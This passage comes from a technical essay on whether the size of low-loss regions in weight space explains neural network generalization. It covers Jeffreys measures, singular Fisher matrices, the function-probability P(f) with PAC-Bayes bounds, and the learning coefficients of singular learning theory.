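So Jeffreys volume can't rank networks by the size of their KL neighborhoods. Scherlis and Belrose measured such neighborhoods around trained networks using a Gaussian measure. With a Jeffreys measure and a nonsingular Fisher matrix, all networks with the same number of parameters would have had the same volume, apart from higher-order corrections.

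A region defined by the training loss can still differ. If $H$ is the Hessian of the loss at a minimum, the Lebesgue volume of the region is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\det H}$, and its Jeffreys volume is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\det F}{\det H}}.$$

Balasubramanian interprets this ratio as the number of distinguishable distributions that fit the data well and regards a high value as a sign of robustness.

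But the ratio is often close to 1. For the coin it is exactly 1 at the best fit, whatever the data. In regression with squared error, $H$ equals the Fisher information on the training inputs plus a term proportional to the remaining errors. The volume hypothesis is mainly about networks that fit the training data exactly. For these networks the error term is zero, so the ratio doesn't distinguish between them.

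Averaging $F$ over a wider population of inputs can move the ratio away from 1, but then a high value is less clearly good. Suppose a linear model has two inputs with unit variance in the population, and the second varies a tenth as much in the training data. The ratio is then 10. The extra volume consists of models that fit the training data about equally well but disagree on new inputs.

### Comparing families of models

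The framework does have a preference for simplicity, but it mainly concerns whole families of models. With a Jeffreys prior, the negative log evidence for a family with $d$ parameters is approximately

$$-\ln p(D\,|\,\hat w) \;+\; \frac{d}{2}\ln\frac{N}{2\pi} \;+\; \ln V \;-\; \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{\det F}{\det H},$$

where $\hat w$ is the best fit and $V = \int\sqrt{\det F}\,dw$ is the family's total Jeffreys volume. The second term penalizes parameters, and the third penalizes a family that can express many distinguishable distributions.

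Suppose we throw a coin 10,000 times and compare a model in which the probability of heads is unknown with one in which the coin is fair. The first model has $d = 1$ and $V = \pi$, so its penalty is $3.7 + 1.1 = 4.8$ nats. The second has no parameters and no penalty. The data favor the first model only if the number of heads differs from 5,000 by more than about 155. If we know that the probability of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, $V$ falls to 0.40 and the penalty to 2.8 nats.

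Two basins of the same network belong to the same family, so they share $d$ and $V$ and can differ only in the fit and the ratio of determinants. Balasubramanian describes an Occam effect within a family, in which a more robust solution has more posterior probability when data are scarce and a more accurate one has more later. For example, if one solution has a loss 0.001 nats lower per observation and the other has a ratio about 150 times as high, the second has more posterior probability until there are about 5,000 observations.

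The parameter penalty suits neural networks poorly. Sun and Nielsen (2019), in *A Geometric Modeling of Occam's Razor in Deep Learning*, point out that it favors shallow networks over deep ones, even though deep networks generalize well. The penalty is also far too large, even for a small network. The MNIST network of Fan and colleagues has 235,146 parameters, so with 60,000 digits the $\tfrac{d}{2}\ln N$ part of the penalty is about 1.3 million nats, whereas encoding the labels by uniform random guessing takes only 138,000 nats.

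### Singular Fisher matrices

For many networks, the Jeffreys density is zero everywhere. If a continuous symmetry moves the weights without changing the network's predictions, the derivative of every predicted log probability is zero along the direction of that movement. The Fisher matrix then has a zero eigenvalue, so its determinant is zero, and so is the Jeffreys density.

Take the network $f(x) = w_2w_1x$, with inputs of unit variance and Gaussian output noise of unit variance. Its Fisher matrix is

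$$F = \begin{pmatrix} w_2^2 & w_1w_2\\ w_1w_2 & w_1^2\end{pmatrix},$$

with determinant $w_1^2w_2^2 - w_1^2w_2^2 = 0$ at every point. The vector $(w_1, -w_2)$, which is the direction of rescaling, has zero Fisher length. Every region therefore has Jeffreys volume zero, and dividing by the total to get a prior means dividing zero by zero. Lebesgue volume had the opposite problem, since it made every low-loss region of a ReLU network infinite.

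In the 784-100-10 ReLU network, rescaling accounts for at least 100 zero eigenvalues, one for each hidden unit. There are at least 100 more if the network uses softmax to turn its ten output scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to all ten scores doesn't change these probabilities, so we can add the same number to all ten weights out of a hidden unit without changing the predictions. This second symmetry holds for any activation function.

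*The Loss Kernel* (2025) calls a model regular where its Fisher matrix is positive definite and singular elsewhere, and describes networks of virtually any architecture as singular models. The matrix can still be positive definite at some settings of the weights. *Non-identifiability distinguishes Neural Networks among Parametric Models* (2025) cites a 1996 theorem by Kenji Fukumizu that a network has a positive definite Fisher matrix if it is "irreducible", which roughly means that no smaller network could compute the same function. The theorem requires inputs that cover the whole input space. No such result can hold for ReLU networks, because their weights can always be rescaled without changing the function. Some networks with smooth activations and a numerical output have a nonzero Jeffreys density at most points.

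Computing the Fisher matrix on a finite set of inputs lowers its rank further. Each digit image contributes at most nine independent directions, because the ten predicted probabilities sum to 1. On 60 images, the matrix for Fan and colleagues' network has a rank of at most 540 out of a possible 235,146.

Changing coordinates doesn't help, because the matrix has the same rank in every coordinate system, as Sun and Nielsen note. *Dead Directions* (2026) observes that the main constructions of standard information geometry require a nonsingular metric, so they don't apply where the matrix loses rank.

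### Repairs

The simplest repair is damping, which replaces $F$ with $F + \varepsilon I$ for a small positive $\varepsilon$, making the determinant positive everywhere. Sun and Nielsen define volume this way in one version of their work and acknowledge that the result depends on the coordinate system. In the two-weight network, the damped volume of a stretch of the low-loss valley is, to leading order, the valley's Fisher width times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the stretch's ordinary length along the symmetry. That length depends on the coordinates, so the volume does too, and because the valley is infinitely long, its total volume is infinite again. Sun and Nielsen control the total by multiplying the density by a Gaussian, which makes the volume depend on the width of a prior again.

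With small datasets, the damped measure largely stops counting distinguishable models. On the 60 images, it uses ordinary distance between weights in at least 234,606 of the 235,146 directions. Kristiadi and colleagues point out that damping is usual in practice and that the damped matrix no longer corresponds to a distance between predicted distributions. They also show that any positive definite matrix gives invariant results if we transform it correctly, but for $\varepsilon I$ that means keeping the original weights as the preferred coordinates.

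Another option is the pseudo-determinant, the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. Like the product of nonzero curvatures, it depends on a network's position along the symmetry, so two regions containing the same functions can get different volumes. It also jumps when the rank changes. A product of 500 eigenvalues isn't comparable with a product of 540, because they correspond to volumes of different dimensions.

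A more principled repair is to measure the set of distinct functions instead of the weights. The two-weight network's function depends only on the product $c = w_1w_2$. The Fisher information for $c$ is 1, so the Jeffreys measure is ordinary length in $c$. The band where $c$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2 has a volume of 0.4, whichever of the equivalent networks we start from. This volume is finite and invariant under both reparameterization and rescaling.

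The set of functions a realistic network can represent is hard to describe, and its dimension varies from place to place. Sun and Nielsen give this as one reason the Jeffreys prior is not well defined for deep networks. They restrict the prior to a smooth surface in weight space on which every small step changes the predictions. A Jeffreys density exists on such a surface, but the surface covers only some of the functions the network can represent.

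None of these repairs removes the dependence on inputs. A network predicts labels given images, so its Fisher information is an average over a distribution of images that someone has to choose. If the distribution contains only the training images, two networks that agree on those count as the same model even if they disagree on every other image. If it contains random pixel patterns, differences on those patterns count as much as errors on real digits, even though they would never matter in use.

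### Limited data

Even when the Fisher matrix is nonsingular, the Jeffreys measure can be misleading for models with many parameters. Abbott and Machta (2022), in *Far from Asymptopia*, trace the problem to the assumption of unlimited data. In their units, a direction of Fisher length $L$ contains about $L$ distinguishable models. If $L$ is far below 1, the data are not enough to distinguish the models at its two ends, but the Jeffreys volume is still proportional to $L$.

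Their simplest example is a cone. One long parameter runs from 0 to 50, in units of the measurement noise, and 25 others describe the cone's thickness, which grows from 0 to at most 1 in each direction. The thickness is too small to observe, so a fair prior on the long parameter would be roughly flat. The Jeffreys prior is instead proportional to the 25th power of the long parameter, so the thinner half of the cone gets only about one part in 67 million of the prior probability. If the measured value is 10, this prior shifts the estimate up by about two standard deviations.

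Abbott and Machta found much larger errors in a model of radioactive decay with several decay rates. They fixed the data at 26 measurements and varied the number of rates. With three rates, the Jeffreys prior gave a reasonable fit. With 26 rates, it put the center of the posterior more than 20 standard deviations from the best fit, and the data gave less than one bit of information about the parameters. A log-normal prior did better, although they had not tried to adapt it to the model's geometry.

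More data would eventually solve the problem, but the amount needed is impractical. Some parameter directions are $10^{-10}$ times as important as the main one, and detecting them would take $10^{20}$ repetitions of the experiment. *Far from Asymptopia* tests small scientific models, not neural networks, so the size of the effect may not carry over. Deep networks do seem similar to these models, since most of their Fisher eigenvalues are close to zero and a few are large.

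Abbott and Machta recommend the prior that maximizes the information we expect to gain from the data. It approaches the Jeffreys prior as the amount of data grows without limit. With less data, it puts its weight at the extremes of the unobservable directions, where the model reduces to one with fewer parameters. It is also invariant under reparameterization, so a prior can be invariant and still favor simple models. But it depends on how much data we plan to collect, and it is difficult to compute even for small models.

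Later work has not settled on a replacement. *Alleviating prior dependencies for DESI DR1 clustering fits through reparameterization* (2026), a cosmology paper, warns that in high dimensions the Jeffreys prior can be numerically unstable and can bring back the biases it was meant to prevent, but still uses it for parameters that are not of direct interest. For neural networks, *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) advocates a Gaussian prior with equal variance in every direction. Sun and Nielsen object to Gaussian priors because these priors change under reparameterization and count equivalent networks more than once. But their complexity formula for the Gaussian case has an advantage over the Jeffreys one because its penalty grows with the rank of the Hessian and not with the number of weights, so free directions do not add to the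 penalty.

### Whether all functions should count equally

Counting equivalent networks more than once is a fault if the aim is to treat distinguishable models equally, but it may be an important part of explaining why networks generalize.

Consider a network with one numerical output and smooth hidden units, such as tanh units, each with 784 incoming weights. If one unit's outgoing weight is 0.01 instead of 1, its incoming weights have a hundredth of the effect on the output. To leading order, the KL neighborhood then has $100^{784} = 10^{1,568}$ times the Lebesgue volume. Lebesgue volume therefore gives much more weight to this network, which is close to a simpler one because the hidden unit is almost switched off. The Jeffreys density is lower by the same factor, which cancels the advantage.

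The same thing happens when we compare architectures. The one-weight network $f(x) = cx$ and the two-weight network $f(x) = w_2w_1x$ can compute exactly the same functions, so the Jeffreys measure on functions is the same for both. But if every weight has a standard normal prior, functions close to zero are more probable under the two-weight network. The one-weight network is 1.6 times as likely to have a slope within 0.05 of 0 as within 0.05 of 1, while for the two-weight network the factor is nearly 10.

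A defender of the Jeffreys measure can answer that such preferences are artifacts of the parameterization, and that anyone who expects simple functions should state that expectation explicitly as a density on functions. Balasubramanian similarly argues that people who use uniform priors on parameters usually mean that all distributions are equally likely, and that the parameterization adds a preference they did not intend. The opposing view is that the map from weights to functions is part of the learning system, because training starts from random weights, not random functions. On that view, a measure that gives every distinguishable function the same volume removes the preference that the volume hypothesis uses to explain generalization.

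## The probability of the implemented function

Another approach keeps the preference for some functions over others and tries to measure it. Two networks that give the same answers have the same test error, however different their weights are. A group around the Oxford physicist Ard Louis therefore defines the size of a function as the total prior probability of all the weights that implement it, wherever they lie in weight space. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) argued that this size varies enormously between functions and that this variation is the fundamental reason networks generalize.

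### Definition

Choose a finite list of inputs. On that list, a classifier's function $f$ is just the list of labels it gives. Let $M(w)$ be the labels that the network with weights $w$ produces, and let $p(w)$ be the prior density. The probability of the function is

$$P(f) = \int \mathbb{1}[M(w) = f]\;p(w)\,dw,$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the network produces exactly the labels in $f$ and 0 otherwise. $P(f)$ is the chance that a network drawn at random from the prior labels every input on the list as $f$ does. The probabilities of all possible lists of labels add up to 1.

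For example, the one-unit ReLU network $w_2\max(w_1x, 0)$ can classify the inputs $x = 1$ and $x = -1$ by assigning label 1 when its output is positive and label 0 otherwise. If $w_2$ is negative, both labels are 0. If both weights are positive, the labels are 1 and 0. If $w_1$ is negative and $w_2$ is positive, they are 0 and 1. Under independent normal priors with mean zero, these three functions have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. No setting of the weights gives label 1 to both inputs, so that function has probability 0. The first three functions each occupy an infinite area of weight space, but their probabilities are finite and not all equal.

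### Invariance

Like any prior mass, $P(f)$ stays the same under a change of coordinates, but it is also invariant under symmetries. If $T$ is a symmetry, $w$ and $T(w)$ implement the same function, so both belong to the set of weights that $P(f)$ measures, and moving a network from $w$ to $T(w)$ doesn't change that set. In the small example, multiplying $w_1$ by a positive number and dividing $w_2$ by it never changes the sign of either weight.

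$P(f)$ includes the neighborhoods of both $w$ and its rescaled copy $T(w)$, whichever one training found, so the prior does not have to treat them equally. A Gaussian, for example, gives the two neighborhoods different masses. $P(f)$ also includes every reordering of the hidden units and any other weights that produce the same labels. The negative results that EleutherAI reported for prior mass concern the region around one network at a time, so they do not directly count against $P(f)$.

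### A bound on the error

A short theorem connects $P(f)$ to generalization. Zhang and colleagues take it from a 1998 paper by David McAllester that preceded the full PAC-Bayes theorems. Draw $m$ training examples at random. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every function with zero training error has a true error $\epsilon(f)$ of at most

$$\epsilon(f) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(f)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{m}.$$

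The proof starts from the probability that a function with error $\epsilon$ labels all $m$ random examples correctly, which is $(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-m\epsilon}$. If the function's error is above the bound, this probability is less than $\delta P(f)$. The probability that at least one such function fits the training set is at most the sum of these probabilities over all such functions. That sum is at most $\delta$ because the values of $P(f)$ add up to 1.

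For example, suppose a function with $P(f) = 10^{-100}$ fits 10,000 examples, and let $\delta = 0.01$. The two logarithms are 230.3 and 4.6, so the error is at most $234.9/10{,}000$, or about 2.3%. The bound can therefore be useful even when the function is extremely improbable. With only 500 examples, the bound for the same function is 47%, barely below the 50% error rate of random guessing between two classes.

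The theorem holds for any prior fixed before seeing the training data. Suppose someone gives one labeling rule a prior probability of 1/2. If the rule then fits all 10,000 training examples, the bound on its error is 0.05%. With a prior probability of $10^{-100}$, the bound would be 2.3%. Both bounds are valid, so the theorem does not determine which prior to use.

Zhang and colleagues cite a result that the bound is tightest on average when the prior gives each function the probability that the learning algorithm arrives at it. This supports using the initialization distribution as the prior only if training roughly follows that distribution. Mingard and others argued in a 2021 comparison of SGD with Bayesian sampling that it does.

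### Bounding the average error

Valle Pérez and colleagues used a related theorem about the whole set $U$ of functions that fit the training data. Let $\bar\epsilon$ be the average error when we pick functions from $U$ with probability proportional to $P(f)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$-\ln(1-\bar\epsilon) \le \frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(U)} + \ln\frac{2m}{\delta}}{m-1}.$$

$P(U)$ is the probability that a random network fits all the training data. This is MacKay's evidence when the likelihood is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 otherwise. It is the sum of the probabilities of the many functions that fit the data, so it can be far larger than the probability of any one of them, which makes the bound correspondingly tighter.

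*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) attributes the success of this bound partly to its use of functions instead of weights. However, the proof covers only functions sampled in proportion to $P(f)$, so applying it to SGD requires assuming that SGD samples functions in similar proportions. One can construct bounds that improve as the evidence increases, but Lotfi and colleagues find only limited connections between the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks and either the evidence or generalization.

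$P(U)$ also has the same value for every network that fits the same training set, so to compare two such networks we need $P(f)$ for each.

### Why some functions are so probable

To measure $P(f)$ directly, Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. There are only 128 possible inputs, so a function is a string of 128 bits, and the network can produce almost all of the $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible strings. They drew up to $10^{10}$ random settings of the weights and counted how often each string appeared. The function of rank $r$ had a probability close to

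$$\frac{1}{r\,\ln(2^{128})} \approx \frac{1}{88.7\,r}.$$

If this formula holds for every rank, the most common function has a probability of about 1%, the millionth has a probability of about one in 90 million, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in rank contains the same 2.6% of the prior mass, so most of the draws in a sample of $10^8$ would be functions with an expected count below one. The sample therefore measures the probabilities of the common functions well, but the formula is an extrapolation for the rest.

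All the common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured simplicity with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for strings with repeated patterns. They explained the result with a bound from algorithmic information theory,

$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde K(f) + b},$$

where $\tilde K(f)$ approximates the length of the shortest description of $f$, and $a$ and $b$ don't depend on $f$. As they acknowledge, the bound does not prove that a network prefers any functions at all. It shows that if there is a strong preference, it must be for simple ones.

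For a simpler network, a single layer with no bias and binary inputs, some functions are provably more likely than others. *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs* (Louis, 2025) describes a proof that if we draw this network's weights at random, every possible number of 1s among its outputs is equally likely. With seven input bits, there are 128 possible inputs, and the number of 1s ranges from 0 to 127 because the all-zero input always gives 0. The function that is always 0 therefore has a probability of 1/128, whereas choosing the 128 labels by coin flips would produce it with probability $2^{-128}$.

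### Log P(f) and flatness in trained networks

In 2021 Zhang and colleagues compared $\log P(f)$ with flatness. They measured sharpness mainly by the largest increase in loss within a small box around the trained weights, and used its reciprocal as flatness.

They first estimated $P(f)$ for the seven-bit network from $10^8$ random draws. They also trained the network many times with SGD and kept the 1,000 functions it found most often. The more probable functions were generally flatter, and the flattest were the constant ones, which give every input the same label. These networks had learned all 128 inputs, leaving none for a test set, so the experiment connects flatness to $P(f)$ but not to test error.

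The image experiments also measured test error. One task was to separate the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with 500 training and 1,000 test images. The other was to distinguish cars from cats in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training and 2,000 test images. Zhang and colleagues used small fully connected networks for both tasks. For CIFAR-10, they also used ResNet-50, a much larger convolutional network. To get networks with a wide range of test errors, they added mislabeled images to the training data, much as in the poisoning experiments. All the networks still fit the correctly labeled training images perfectly.

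With ordinary SGD, they describe the correlation between $\log P(f)$ and test error as "excellent" and the correlation between flatness and test error as much more scattered. With Adam, and with Entropy-SGD, which is designed to find flat regions, the flatness correlation broke down, while the $\log P(f)$ correlation looked almost the same. Momentum, Adagrad and RMSProp also broke the flatness correlation, but gradient descent on the full training set did not. This breakdown was weaker for ResNet-50 trained with Adam. On the digits, the pattern was the same with 10,000 training images.

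In another experiment, they trained a digit classifier until it made no training errors, which took 140 passes through the data, and then kept training it. Its function and $P(f)$ stayed the same, but its sharpness kept falling because the loss was still decreasing. About 500 passes later, they rescaled the weights by a factor of 5.9 without changing the function. Sharpness jumped, while $P(f)$ was at first unaffected. But the rescaling made the gradients so large that the next SGD steps changed the function and introduced training errors. $P(f)$ rose, since a random jump is more likely to land on a probable function, and then the network returned to nearly the same function as before. With a factor of 5.0, sharpness still jumped but the function stayed the same.

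The constancy of $P(f)$ under rescaling follows from its definition, so the experiment was not needed to establish it. The correlation with test error is a real finding, though it has a fairly simple explanation. By the chain rule for probabilities,

$$\log P(f) = \log P(\text{training labels}) + \log P(\text{test labels}\,|\,\text{training labels}).$$

All the networks in a comparison have the same training labels, so the first term is the same for each. The second is the probability that a Bayesian learner with the same prior and training data would give to the labels the network predicts on the test set. Suppose this learner gave each correct test label a probability of 95%, independently of the others. Each mistake by the network would then lower $\log P(f)$ by $\ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.9$ nats, so $\log P(f)$ would fall linearly with the number of errors. It should therefore track test error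 closely whenever Bayesian learning with that prior generalizes well.

The results are therefore evidence that the prior suits these image tasks. They are weaker evidence about small differences between normally trained networks, because the mislabeled images created much larger differences. Zhang and colleagues note that they know of no tight bound for individual functions.

### The scale of each layer's prior

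$P(f)$ still depends on a prior. The prior's width was one of the main problems with measuring the mass of a single region, but for $P(f)$ it is not a problem in one important kind of network.

Consider a ReLU classifier without biases. Draw every weight in layer $l$ from a standard normal distribution and multiply it by the scale $\sigma_l$. Since $\max(0, az) = a\max(0, z)$ for positive $a$, each scale passes straight through to the output. If $Z$ denotes the weights before scaling, the output scores are

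$$F_{\sigma Z}(x) = (\sigma_1\sigma_2\cdots\sigma_L)\,F_Z(x).$$

Multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change which is largest, or the sign of a single score. Each draw $Z$ therefore gives the same labels whatever the scales are, so $P(f)$ doesn't depend on the scales. This holds for any distribution of $Z$, including uniform priors.

Using $P(f)$ also weakens the objection that training moves weights far into the tail of the prior. If training doubles all the weights of a bias-free ReLU classifier, halving them again does not change any label. $P(f)$ includes the prior mass around both sets of weights, so an increase in norm alone does not change it.

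Only the scale of whole layers cancels in this way. The architecture can change $P(f)$, and so can the shape of the distribution within a layer, for example if weights from some pixels have a wider prior than others. The scale of the biases relative to the weights can also change it. With a bias $b$, the one-unit network becomes $w_2\max(w_1x + b, 0)$. It can now give label 1 to both $x = 1$ and $x = -1$, which requires $w_2 > 0$ and $b > |w_1|$. If all three parameters have the same standard deviation, this function has a probability of 12.5%. If $w_1$ has a standard deviation ten times that of $b$, the probability drops to 1.6%. The probability depends only on the ratio of these two standard deviations.

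Valle Pérez and colleagues found that Gaussian and uniform priors with several variances gave nearly the same curve of probability against rank. The scale argument explains part of this stability, but it is no reason to expect the same stability in networks with other activation functions.

### Initialization in tanh networks

The tanh function is close to $z$ for small $z$ and levels off at $\pm1$ for large $z$, so scaling a layer's weights does not simply scale its output. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* to vary the prior while keeping the architecture fixed. Their tanh networks had seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units, with Gaussian initial weights whose scale $\sigma_w$ they varied from 1 to 8. When $\sigma_w$ is large, such networks are in a "chaotic" regime, where small differences between inputs grow from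 layer to layer.

At $\sigma_w = 1$, the preference for simple functions was similar to that of ReLU networks. It weakened as $\sigma_w$ increased, whereas in ReLU networks it barely changed. Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. Networks that started with $\sigma_w = 8$ generalized much worse than those with $\sigma_w = 1$ when the target function was simple, but both did poorly when it was very complex.

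The preference was still strong at $\sigma_w = 8$. By their estimate, the simplest functions were about $10^{25}$ times as probable as the average function. This was not enough because complex functions are so numerous. The number of functions with complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$. If each has a probability proportional to $2^{-\alpha K}$, their combined probability is proportional to

$$2^K \times 2^{-\alpha K} = 2^{(1-\alpha)K}.$$

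With $\alpha = 1$ the two effects cancel, and a random network is equally likely to implement a function of any complexity. With $\alpha = 0.9$ and two groups of functions whose complexities differ by 100 bits, each simpler function is still $10^{27}$ times as probable as each complex one, but a random draw is about 1,000 times as likely to come from the complex group. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution over complexity at $\sigma_w = 1$ and one concentrated on complex functions at $\sigma_w = 8$.

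Changing the initialization also changes where training starts and the size of the gradients, which might have caused the difference in test error. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the results without any training. For each level of complexity, they multiplied its prior probability by the chance that the most accurate functions at that level would fit the training data. The predictions matched the main trends in the complexity of the functions that SGD found, at both values of $\sigma_w$. In this small system, the change in $P(f)$ seems to account for most of the effect. Larger initial weights also raised the test error of tanh networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but Mingard and colleagues could not calculate these predictions there and relied on the similarity to the small system.

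The experiment also shows how much the bound depends on the prior. Suppose a constant function has a probability of 1% under one prior, about that of the most common function in the ReLU network. Under a second prior, with $\sigma_w = 8$, the estimate for the simplest functions implies a probability of about $3\times10^{-14}$. If the constant function fits 64 training examples, both priors give valid bounds on its error, but with $\delta = 0.01$ the bound is 14% under the first prior and 56% under the second.

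### The choice of inputs

A 28-by-28 grayscale image has $256^{784}$, or about $10^{1,888}$, possible values, so nobody can compute a function's probability on all of them. Zhang and colleagues instead use the training and test images together. Louis notes that, strictly speaking, the notation for $f$ should include the set of inputs.

Adding inputs never raises $P(f)$, since the network has to match more labels. How much $P(f)$ falls depends on how predictable the new labels are. With 1,000 new labels, it falls by a factor of about 23,000 if each label has a 99% chance given the earlier ones, and by a factor of about $10^{301}$ if each is a coin flip. We can therefore compare the probabilities of two functions only if we compute them on the same inputs. On the training inputs alone, all networks with zero training error implement the same function, so they all have the same $P(f)$.

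$P(f)$ also depends on the kind of inputs on the list, as the Fisher information does. Including random pixel patterns would affect it, even though they never occur in use.

The choice also affects what the bound means. If $f$ covers the training and test images together, $\epsilon(f)$ is the share of wrong labels among all of them. The test error is then 1.5 times $\epsilon(f)$ with 500 training and 1,000 test images, and 3.5 times $\epsilon(f)$ with 5,000 and 2,000. Zhang and colleagues treat $\epsilon(f)$ as equal to the test error because the training images contribute no mistakes, but those images still count toward the total. The correlations are unaffected, because the factor is the same for every network in a comparison.

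### Continuous outputs

$P(f)$ is defined over functions that output discrete labels, so two networks can implement the same function even if one labels an image "cat" with 51% probability and the other with 99%. Ignoring confidence makes $P(f)$ independent of layer scale but useless for studying differences in confidence.

If a network predicts real numbers, such as prices, any exact list of outputs normally has probability zero. Zhang and colleagues note that we can use a probability density over functions instead, but a density depends on the coordinates used for the outputs. Suppose one function predicts a price of \$10 and another predicts \$1,000. Measuring prices by their logarithm multiplies the first function's density by 10 and the second's by 1,000, which can change which density is larger.

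Alternatively, we could count all networks whose outputs are within some tolerance of $f$. The probability is then positive, but we have to choose the tolerance. A tolerance of one dollar is the same as a tolerance of 1% for a \$100 item, but ten times stricter for a \$1,000 item. $P(f)$ avoids the choice of coordinates on weight space, but in regression we have to make a similar choice for the outputs. Mingard and colleagues restrict their method to classification and leave its connection to theories of continuous regression for future work.

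### Gaussian-process estimates

Counting random draws works only for the most probable functions. If $P(f) = 10^{-100}$, we would need about $10^{100}$ draws to see $f$ once. For image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues therefore used an approximation based on very wide networks.

As the hidden layers of a random network become infinitely wide, the network approaches a Gaussian process, meaning that its output scores on any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. The architecture and the prior determine the covariance matrix of these scores, called the kernel, which measures how strongly the scores for each pair of inputs vary together. In a two-class problem, $P(f)$ is the probability that every score has the sign that $f$ requires. With 1,500 images, this is the Gaussian probability of one corner of a 1,500-dimensional space. No practical exact formula exists, so Zhang and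 colleagues used a further approximation called expectation propagation. For ResNet-50, they also had to estimate the kernel from random networks.

The main concern is feature learning, in which training changes the hidden layers to detect patterns useful for the task. In the infinitely wide limit, the kernel is fixed before training. A finite network has a different kernel for each setting of its hidden weights, and its true $P(f)$ averages over all of them. Rare settings can dominate this average. If hidden weights with a prior probability of $10^{-50}$ detect the right patterns and raise the probability of $f$ to $10^{-20}$, they alone contribute $10^{-70}$ to $P(f)$. An estimate based on one fixed kernel might give $10^{-100}$, which is too small by 30 orders of magnitude.

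The approximation has done well in the available checks, but these used small problems. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that it closely reproduced the evidence of finite networks, and Mingard and colleagues found that it agreed with SGD on the seven-bit problem even though their networks were only 40 units wide. Mingard and colleagues think feature learning probably helps explain why deep networks outperform other methods on large datasets. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, also use a Gaussian process to evaluate the bound based on $P(U)$, and they mention the absence of feature learning as a limitation of the bound.

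## Comparing how fast volume grows instead of how large it is

$P(f)$ removes the coordinates of weight space by adding up all the weights that produce the same labels. Another approach still uses the low-loss region around a single network, but compares how fast regions shrink as the loss threshold falls rather than their size at one threshold. It comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose Fisher matrix can be singular.

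### The volume law

Let $K(w)$ be the excess loss, the amount by which the loss at $w$ exceeds its minimum. The loss is now an average over the whole distribution that the data come from, not over the training set. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights with $K(w) \le \epsilon$ inside some bounded part of weight space. Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, derives the form of this volume for small $\epsilon$:

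$$V(\epsilon) \sim c\,\epsilon^{k}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $k$ is the learning coefficient, which most papers write as $\lambda$. The whole number $m$ is its multiplicity. The law requires $K$ to be analytic, meaning that a power series represents it near every point.

If the loss is quadratic in all $d$ directions around a single best point, then $k = d/2$ and $m = 1$. If the best weights instead form a curve or surface, $k$ is lower because the region shrinks in fewer directions.

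Take two weights $x$ and $y$, each between −1 and 1, and the loss $(xy)^2$. A network that multiplies its input by both weights has this loss when the correct output is always zero. With $s = \sqrt{\epsilon}$, the low-loss region is the set where $|xy| \le s$. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, it consists of a strip of area $s$, where $x < s$, and the area under the curve $y = s/x$ from $x = s$ to $x = 1$, which is $s\ln(1/s)$. The total is

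$$V(\epsilon) = 4s\left(1+\ln\tfrac{1}{s}\right) = 2\,\epsilon^{1/2}\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} + 4\,\epsilon^{1/2},$$

so $k = 1/2$ and $m = 2$. For the loss $x^2+y^2$ the region is a disc of area $\pi\epsilon$, so $k = 1$ and $m = 1$.

| Threshold $\epsilon$ | Area for $(xy)^2$ | Area for $x^2+y^2$ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 1.32 | 0.031 | 42 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.22 | 0.0003 | 710 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.0041 | 0.00000003 | 130,000 |

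Both losses have two weights and a minimum of zero at the origin, but lowering the threshold from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-8}$ divides the first area by 55 and the second by 10,000.

For harder cases, Watanabe uses a 1964 theorem by Heisuke Hironaka. It guarantees that we can cover the region with patches, each with coordinates $u$ in which the loss is a product of powers $u_j^{2q_j}$ and the density of the measure is a product of powers $|u_j|^{h_j}$, up to a positive factor. In a single coordinate, $u^{2q} \le \epsilon$ means $|u| \le \epsilon^{1/(2q)}$, and the density $|u|^h$ gives this interval a size proportional to $\epsilon^{(h+1)/(2q)}$. The learning coefficient is the smallest of these exponents:

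$$k = \min_j \frac{h_j+1}{2q_j}.$$

We take the minimum over all the patches, and $m$ is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that reach it. The loss $(xy)^2$ is already a product, and both coordinates give $1/2$. For $x^2+y^2$, setting $x = u$ and $y = uv$ turns the loss into $u^2(1+v^2)$ and the area element into $|u|\,du\,dv$, so the exponent is $(1+1)/2 = 1$.

### Why the choice of measure drops out

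Suppose we replace Lebesgue volume with a measure whose density stays between two positive constants, $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$, throughout the region. The new size $V_p$ then satisfies

$$p_{\min}\,V(\epsilon) \le V_p(\epsilon) \le p_{\max}\,V(\epsilon).$$

The density can change $c$ but not $k$ or $m$, because a different $k$ or $m$ would make the ratio of the two sizes go to zero or infinity. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) therefore needs to assume only that the prior is smooth and positive everywhere. The prior's precise form doesn't otherwise affect the learning coefficients. Changing the width of a Gaussian prior could reverse a comparison of prior masses, but it doesn't affect $k$.

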